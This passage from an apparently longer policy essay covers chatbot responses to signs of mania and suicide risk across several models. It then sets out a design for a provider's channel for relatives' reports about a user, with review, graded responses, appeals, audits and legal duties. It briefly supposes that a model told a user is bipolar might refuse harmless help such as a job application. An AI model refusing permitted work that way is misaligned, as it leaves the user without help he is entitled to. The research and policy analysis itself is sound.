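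The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models in June and July 2026:

| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks scattered | At least gently suggested support, remarks scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
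| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

The low figures partly reflect a demanding standard, since GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of the scattered conversations. The researchers also scored only the last reply, so a model that had recommended a doctor five turns earlier got no credit. They tested the models without the extra instructions and safety systems that companies add to their products. One of the researchers scored 80 of the replies and agreed closely with the judge, which was itself a Claude model and might be expected to favour Claude.

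The researchers suggest that GPT-5.5 may have done badly because OpenAI tells its models not to override what a user asks for. This explanation is not very convincing, because in the Iceland example OpenAI wants the model to respond to signs of mania even though the user asked for flights. The model may simply have failed to do what OpenAI intended.

The results support listening to relatives. Ruth's letter would put the sleeplessness, the medication and the deposit in one place, and GPT-5.5 met the standard about twenty times as often when it received the remarks together. But those remarks came from the user, and a model should give less weight to the same list from somebody else. A request in a note to consider everything Daniel has said so far might also help, without making any claim about him. In a study of suicide risk by Liu and colleagues, which the Oxford researchers cite, three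 assistants responded appropriately 50% of the time when the user's messages came over five turns. This rose to 87.5% when a single prompt combined the messages and told the assistants to consider all of them, though the study can't show which change helped.

The product also matters. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 simulated conversations of 20 turns in which an AI played people in suicidal crisis. They counted harmful behaviour by the chatbots, such as validating harmful beliefs or taking the place of human contact. Between 58% and 95% of conversations with companion apps (Replika and three Character.AI characters) contained at least five instances, compared with 10% to 23% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. A note asking for caution might be less effective on a companion app, where the character is designed to be a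 devoted best friend.

Neither experiment gave a model the same conversation with and without a diagnosis, so they do not show how the word "bipolar" in a note would affect its replies. Dohnány and colleagues point out that models can pick up psychiatric stigma from their training text. A model that read "bipolar" might refuse to help Daniel with an ordinary job application, or treat a good mood as a symptom. A developer could test this by running each conversation without a note, with a diagnosis, and with a note that only asks the model to check on sleep before large purchases. More than one clinician should judge the replies, because in another study, three psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating 360 chatbot replies. If the diagnosis led to more refusals of harmless requests but no better response to warning signs, the provider should leave it out of the note.

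## Designing and auditing a reporting channel

Before a provider adds a note about Daniel to the model's instructions, someone has to read Ruth's letter, check what they can and decide how to respond. This section describes one way to organise that work. The time limits are suggestions, except where a law sets them.

### Taking in the report

Ruth finds the provider's form on a Tuesday evening in October. It first asks whether anyone is in danger right now. If she answers yes, it gives her the emergency number and tells her how to reach a crisis team, because she knows where Daniel lives and the company may not. It then asks:

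- What have you seen or heard yourself, and when?
- How do you know this person, and how often do you see them?
- Which email address or phone number do they use for their account?
- Is there a separation, custody case, court order or dispute about money between you?
- Could you be in danger if they found out about this report?
- What would you like us to do?

The form has no field for a diagnosis or for copies of Daniel's chats. A liar can deny that there is a dispute, but if the reviewer later finds one, the denial becomes evidence against the report.

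The company sends a code to Ruth's phone, which shows only that the person reporting controls that number. It asks for proof of identity only if it is considering a strong response, since a passport check would put off honest relatives and wouldn't stop Nadia's husband, Mark, who could pass it. If a psychiatrist writes, staff ring the clinic on a number from a public register, not the one on the letterhead. They accept anonymous reports, but only as grounds for offering the user support.

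The reviewer asks Ruth how she knows about the medication, then records that she found an unopened box and leaves open whether Daniel has stopped taking it.

The reviewer waits until then to look for an account, and searches by email address because many people share the same name. Whatever the search finds, the company sends Ruth the same reply, thanking her and explaining that it can't say whether an account exists or what it will do.

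The company's reply should have the same wording and arrive after the same delay whether or not it finds an account. If it replied in ten minutes when it found no account and in two days when it found one, Mark could work out whether Nadia used the chatbot. Follow-up questions would also reveal this if staff asked them only after finding an account, so the reviewer questions Ruth before searching. This wastes some time on reports that match no account.

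A reviewer with training in domestic abuse then considers whether the sender might be trying to control the user. An abusive partner would want to know what a woman has typed or whether she is planning to leave. Ruth also asked what Daniel had been saying, so a request for this information is a reason for care but doesn't prove abuse. When the sender is a partner or former partner, the company should avoid any message or change that the sender might see on a shared device, and should not restrict the account without independent evidence. It should still read the report, because a former partner may be the one in danger, as Jane Doe was.

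### Checking the claim and deciding

Ruth wrote that Daniel had slept about three hours a night since Sunday and had paid a deposit on a hotel. The reviewer starts with the times he used his account, which reveal much less than his messages. He was active between one and five in the morning on both nights since Sunday, but on only two nights in all of August. This fits her report, though he could also have been working to a deadline. If he had not used the account at night, that would be weak evidence against her report, because he could have been awake using another chatbot.

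Since the activity supports a specific and potentially serious claim, the reviewer searches the past two weeks of chats for the facts Ruth reported and reads only the matching passages, which mention the deposit but not the medication. Before opening any chats, the reviewer should write down what would count against the report, because someone looking for mania in two weeks of an enthusiastic man's messages will probably find it.

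The reviewer decides to give the model the two-week note about sleep and large purchases. The record gives the evidence for each claim, the reason for the decision and the date the measure ends. It also links to any earlier flags or reports so that reviewers can consider them together, which seems not to have happened in Doe v. OpenAI. A stronger measure would need a second reviewer's agreement.

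### Notice, appeal and deletion

When Daniel next opens the app, a notice tells him what has changed, when the change will end and how to object, but it doesn't name Ruth. In Europe, data protection law would probably require the notice to mention the letter.

The notice should not describe Daniel as ill. A California bill would set a similar rule for pauses in conversations with companion chatbots. Companies could not call a pause a punishment or give the user a diagnosis (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1988*, 2026).

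Daniel objects at three in the morning. A different reviewer has three days to decide. If nobody decides in time, the measure ends, so Daniel doesn't suffer for the company's delays. If he showed that his psychiatrist had moved him to another drug, the reviewer would correct the record but could still keep the measure because of the sleeplessness and the deposit. Before lifting any restriction, the reviewer should check for other reports about the account.

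The company deletes a report within a week if it matches no account. If the company closes a report without action, it keeps the report for 60 days so that auditors can examine it. If it acts on a report, it keeps the report for six months after the measure ends. It may need to keep some information for longer to recognise senders who repeatedly make false reports. The date, the outcome and a code for the sender would be enough, and the company could delete these after a year.

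OpenAI keeps a contact's details for as long as its Trusted Contact feature needs them, and may keep some information longer for legal, security or abuse-prevention reasons. A reporting channel should set a time limit on such exceptions, because a letter about somebody's mania is much more sensitive than a friend's phone number.

### A graded response

| Response | Evidence needed | Harm if the report is false |
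|---|---|---|
| Advice to the sender | None beyond the report | Some wasted staff time |
| Support offered to the user, such as a helpline number | A specific concern, even from an anonymous sender | Annoyance or embarrassment |
| Changed model behaviour, such as questions before large purchases | First-hand observations from a sender the company can contact, and nothing in the account that clearly contradicts them | Less useful replies and some loss of trust |
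| Limits on use, such as a night-time pause | Support from the account itself, and a second reviewer's agreement | Lost work, or no company at night |
| Suspension | Strong evidence of serious rule-breaking or danger to others, or a valid court order | Loss of records, help and perhaps the user's only confidant |
| Emergency referral | Specific, credible signs of serious harm soon | A frightening visit, possible detention and exposure of private chats |

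A calculation shows why some responses can be justified by weaker evidence than others. Let *p* be the probability that a report is right, *B* the benefit of responding if it is right, and *H* the harm of responding if it is wrong. Responding does more good than harm on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*).

Suppose that asking Daniel about his sleep would do 10 units of good if Ruth is right and 1 unit of harm if she is wrong. If the chance that she is right is above 1/11, or about 9%, the company should ask him. Suspending his account might do no more good than asking, because he can open another chatbot, but it could do 40 units of harm if she is wrong. In that case, the company should suspend it only if the chance that she is right is above 40/50, or 80%.

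Emergency referrals don't fit neatly at the top of this scale. A visit from the police or a crisis team might do 50 units of harm to someone who is well but 500 units of good to someone who would otherwise die tonight, so the threshold is again about 9%. A modest chance of an imminent death could justify a referral but not a suspension. However, the benefit should include only what the company's call adds. If Ruth is already on the phone to the crisis team, a second call might add only 20 units of good, which raises the threshold to about 71%. The company should usually help her make the call, and should make its own when she can't or when the account contains something urgent that she doesn't know.

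These numbers are invented, and a company that wanted to restrict accounts could choose numbers that justified doing so. But some evidence suggests that a mild response does little harm. OpenAI tested whether its safety summaries made ordinary conversations worse, and users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. The test was internal and used everyday chats, so it didn't measure how someone would feel after learning that a relative's report had changed the replies.

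AI companies already use mild measures without a report about the user. OpenAI says ChatGPT suggests breaks during very long sessions and refers people who express suicidal intent to helplines. By October 2025, the company was also using a real-time router to handle sensitive conversations differently (OpenAI, 2025). If a classifier's output is enough to justify these changes, Ruth's dated observations should be too.

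Mild harms can add up. If Mark sent a new false report every fortnight, Nadia's chatbot might never stop being cautious with her. The company should renew a measure only if it has new evidence from someone else or from the account. It should also not treat an earlier restriction as evidence for the next one, because acting on a report doesn't make it more likely to be true.

Limits on use are harder to judge. Under AB 1988, as introduced in April 2026, a companion chatbot would warn a user who credibly stated an intent or desire to harm themselves or others. After another such statement within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation and documented a decision. The committee's summary mentions no deadline for the review. A ten-minute pause may encourage the user to ring a helpline, but a pause that lasts until the next afternoon would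 leave a user who has nobody else to turn to without the chatbot overnight. A company should not impose such a pause because of a relative's report unless it can promise a quick review.

### Four kinds of channel

A provider could refuse to accept reports at all. No malicious report would then succeed, and users would have one less reason to hide things. But the company would miss important facts, such as a threat made at home or the name of a banned user who has opened a new account. Defenders of this policy can reply that relatives should contact doctors or the police, who can meet the person. This is right for emergencies, but neither a doctor nor a police officer can stop a chatbot from praising the hotel plan. Relatives would also keep writing to the support desk, where staff would have no procedure for their letters.

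Accepting reports only from chosen delegates respects the user's wishes far better. Daniel can decide while he is well who may write and what should follow, much as in an advance directive. But this leaves out people having a first episode and anyone a user threatens. The provider could let threatened people report harassment separately as a breach of its rules, and could invite every new user to name a delegate. Many would ignore the invitation, so some people who most need help would still be left out.

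With open reporting, anyone could send a report, but a report alone could lead only to advice, an offer of support or a short change in the model's behaviour. This would cover first episodes and let Ruth report without a court order. The most serious worry is that the company would not keep the responses mild. After a widely reported death, lawyers and politicians would ask why it had merely told the chatbot to mention sleep, and it might start suspending accounts to protect itself. A promise alone would not reassure me much, but the company could publish the limit and let outside auditors check that staff respect it. That would make a quiet change harder, though the company could still abandon the limit openly.

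The remaining option is to accept reports only from clinicians or courts. They have professional duties and something to lose if they lie, and a court can hear both sides. But confidentiality prevents many clinicians from reporting, courts are slow, and plenty of people in a crisis have neither a psychiatrist nor a court case. Supporters can answer that a slow system is better than one that any angry relative can use. That is a persuasive reason to require a clinician or court before a long suspension, but not before a step as minor as asking Daniel how he slept.

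A provider can combine these designs. Anyone could trigger a mild response, a delegate could trigger whatever the user had authorised, and a long suspension based on the user's condition could require a court order.

### Sanctions for repeated false reports

Article 23 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse* (2025) reproduces, is a useful model for dealing with people who abuse a reporting system. An online platform must warn people who "frequently" submit "manifestly unfounded" notices or complaints, then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. Before suspending processing, it must consider how many unfounded notices the person sent, both in total and as a share of all their notices, how serious the misuse and its consequences were, and, where possible, what the person intended. It must also publish its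 policy on misuse, with examples.

The share of reports that are wrong matters because a clinic that gets four of its 200 reports badly wrong is more reliable than a man who gets all four of his wrong. The word "manifestly" excludes honest mistakes, so Ruth would not face a sanction for misunderstanding the box of lithium. Anyone whose reports the company stops processing should still see the emergency advice on the form, since someone who has repeatedly lied may later report a real emergency.

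Article 23 would be too lenient in Mark's case because it applies only to people who misuse the system frequently, and he needs only one successful lie to harm Nadia. A provider's own policy should let it refuse further reports from anyone who has told one serious, proven lie. Mark could come back with a new phone number, but he would have to start again as an unknown sender.

Article 23 of the DSA probably does not apply to reports about a chatbot user's condition. It binds online platforms, which the DSA defines as services that store information and disseminate it to the public at a user's request (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, 2022). Daniel's conversations are private. Article 23 also covers notices about illegal content, and a report that Daniel is losing sleep is not such a notice.

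On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* notes that all three had reported more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, the threshold for the strictest rules. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) had argued in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a search engine and a platform, partly because people can publish customised GPTs on it. Even if they are right, Article 23 would fit reports about a published GPT much better than a letter about Daniel.

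The classification may matter more for audits. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that OpenAI will have to assess risks such as harm to mental well-being, commission independent audits and give approved researchers access to data from January 2027. It is not settled whether these duties cover ordinary chats that don't search the web, though Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system that OpenAI must assess.

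### Auditing the channel

An auditor should first measure how long people wait for a decision and for an appeal. A single average can hide long waits. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that, for some broad categories of content, the company takes the median time for each subcategory and then the median of those medians, without weighting them by the number of reports. Suppose that two subcategories with five reports each have medians of one and two hours, while a third with 1,000 reports has a median of 90 hours. The published figure would be two hours, although 1,000 of the 1,010 reports were in the slowest subcategory. The operator of a reporting channel should also publish how long the slowest tenth of cases took, and should separate urgent reports from the rest.

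The company should also count each type of response separately. OpenAI includes warnings under "Provision of the service Suspension", so nobody can tell from that total alone how many people lost access.

Comparing outcomes by type of sender would show whether the channel works differently for relatives, clinicians, former partners and anonymous senders. If reviewers often restricted accounts after reports from former partners, and appeals often reversed those restrictions, the abuse screening would need attention. But appeals reveal only some wrongful restrictions. A depressed user may not object, and Nadia may be afraid to. If 2% of restricted users appeal and half of them win, the company can't conclude that only 1% of its restrictions were wrong. Auditors also have to examine restrictions that nobody appealed.

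Missed cases are even harder to find, because the company will rarely learn that a user went into hospital after it decided not to act on a report. It could ask everyone who sent a report, 30 days later, whether anything had changed, without revealing what it had done. Auditors could also look at closed reports that were followed by another report, a police request or a lawsuit. They should judge the original decision without knowing what happened next, since a reviewer's reasonable doubt can look like negligence once someone has died.

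Test reports can reveal problems that the files don't. An auditor could create accounts with scripted conversations, then send reports that are true, mistaken or malicious, and see how reviewers respond. The auditor could also check whether replies reveal that someone has an account by sending one report about a test account and another about an address with no account, then comparing the wording and timing of the replies. Staff should not know which reports are tests, but somebody must be able to stop a test before the company calls the police.

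Auditors can check for unequal treatment by submitting pairs of test reports that differ in one detail. Both reports might describe the same sleepless nights, but only one mentions schizophrenia, or the users have names common in different ethnic groups. If reviewers restrict accounts more often for one version, that detail is the likely reason. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between restriction rates of 10% and 15%, an auditor would need about 680 independent reports of each version. In real cases, auditors should compare how often reviewers make mistakes about each group, because a higher restriction rate could reflect more reports of serious danger.

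### How many cases to check

Suppose that a provider closes 20,000 reports in a year, and an independent auditor wants to know how many of those decisions were wrong. The auditor expects an error rate of around 10% and wants an estimate within three percentage points. For a random sample, the usual formula for 95% confidence is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

Here *n* is the number of cases to check, *p* is the expected error rate and *e* is the acceptable margin. With *p* = 0.10 and *e* = 0.03, the auditor needs to check about 385 cases. If 39 of them contain mistakes, the sample's error rate is about 10%, and the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%, or between 1,400 and 2,600 wrong decisions in the year.

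The total number of reports has little effect on how many need to be checked. A company that closed 200,000 reports would still need to have about 385 checked. But separate estimates for six types of sender would require about 385 cases for each type, or 2,310 in total. At half an hour per case, the smaller audit would take one person about five weeks and the larger one about seven months.

The auditor, not the company, should draw the sample and include reports that staff closed without action. A random sample will contain few emergency referrals and suspensions because they are rare, so the auditor should try to check all of them. Two people should judge each case separately, because the calculation allows for chance in choosing cases but not for an auditor's bad judgement.

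### What companies must publish

California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, will require companies to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. Companies must state how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year. They must also describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts and how they prevent their chatbots from producing responses about suicide. The reports cannot include personal information about users, and the office will post data from them online. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots.

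The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. It could rise because more users were suicidal, because the company had more users, or because its software started offering helplines to people who weren't at risk, such as those writing sad songs. SB 243 also doesn't require the company to report how many relatives wrote in, how long they waited or how many users it restricted by mistake. AB 1988 would add a yearly report on pauses from 2028, but what users typed would trigger those pauses, not outside reports.

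OpenAI publishes more than this in Europe. Its transparency report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, customised GPTs, its developer forum and the video generator Sora. The accompanying data include notices from outsiders, the company's own moderation decisions, complaints and suspensions for misuse. But OpenAI sorts the notices by the content violation the sender alleges. If Ruth used that system, her letter would have no obvious category, and nobody could learn from the totals what happened to reports like hers.

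### Who would read the reports

A reporting channel doesn't work without enough reviewers, and OpenAI has published little about how many it has. OpenAI's job advertisement *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* describes a team that covers urgent user-safety cases around the clock, but gives no headcount. This team may not be the overstretched group that the Pulitzer Center described, so it would be wrong to infer one team's size from the other's.

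OpenAI reportedly has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that the purpose is to improve the company's models, and that the chats can include sensitive personal information. Reading chats to improve a model is different from deciding whether a husband is lying about his wife, so OpenAI could not simply move these contractors to a reporting channel. But their existence makes it harder to argue that employing a few dozen trained reviewers would be impossible.

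A channel that received 200 reports a day and spent 40 minutes on each would need about 27 reviewers working 35 hours a week. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times would take about five people. If reports rose to 220 a day and the company hired nobody, the backlog would grow to 600 in a month, and a new report would wait three days before anyone opened it.
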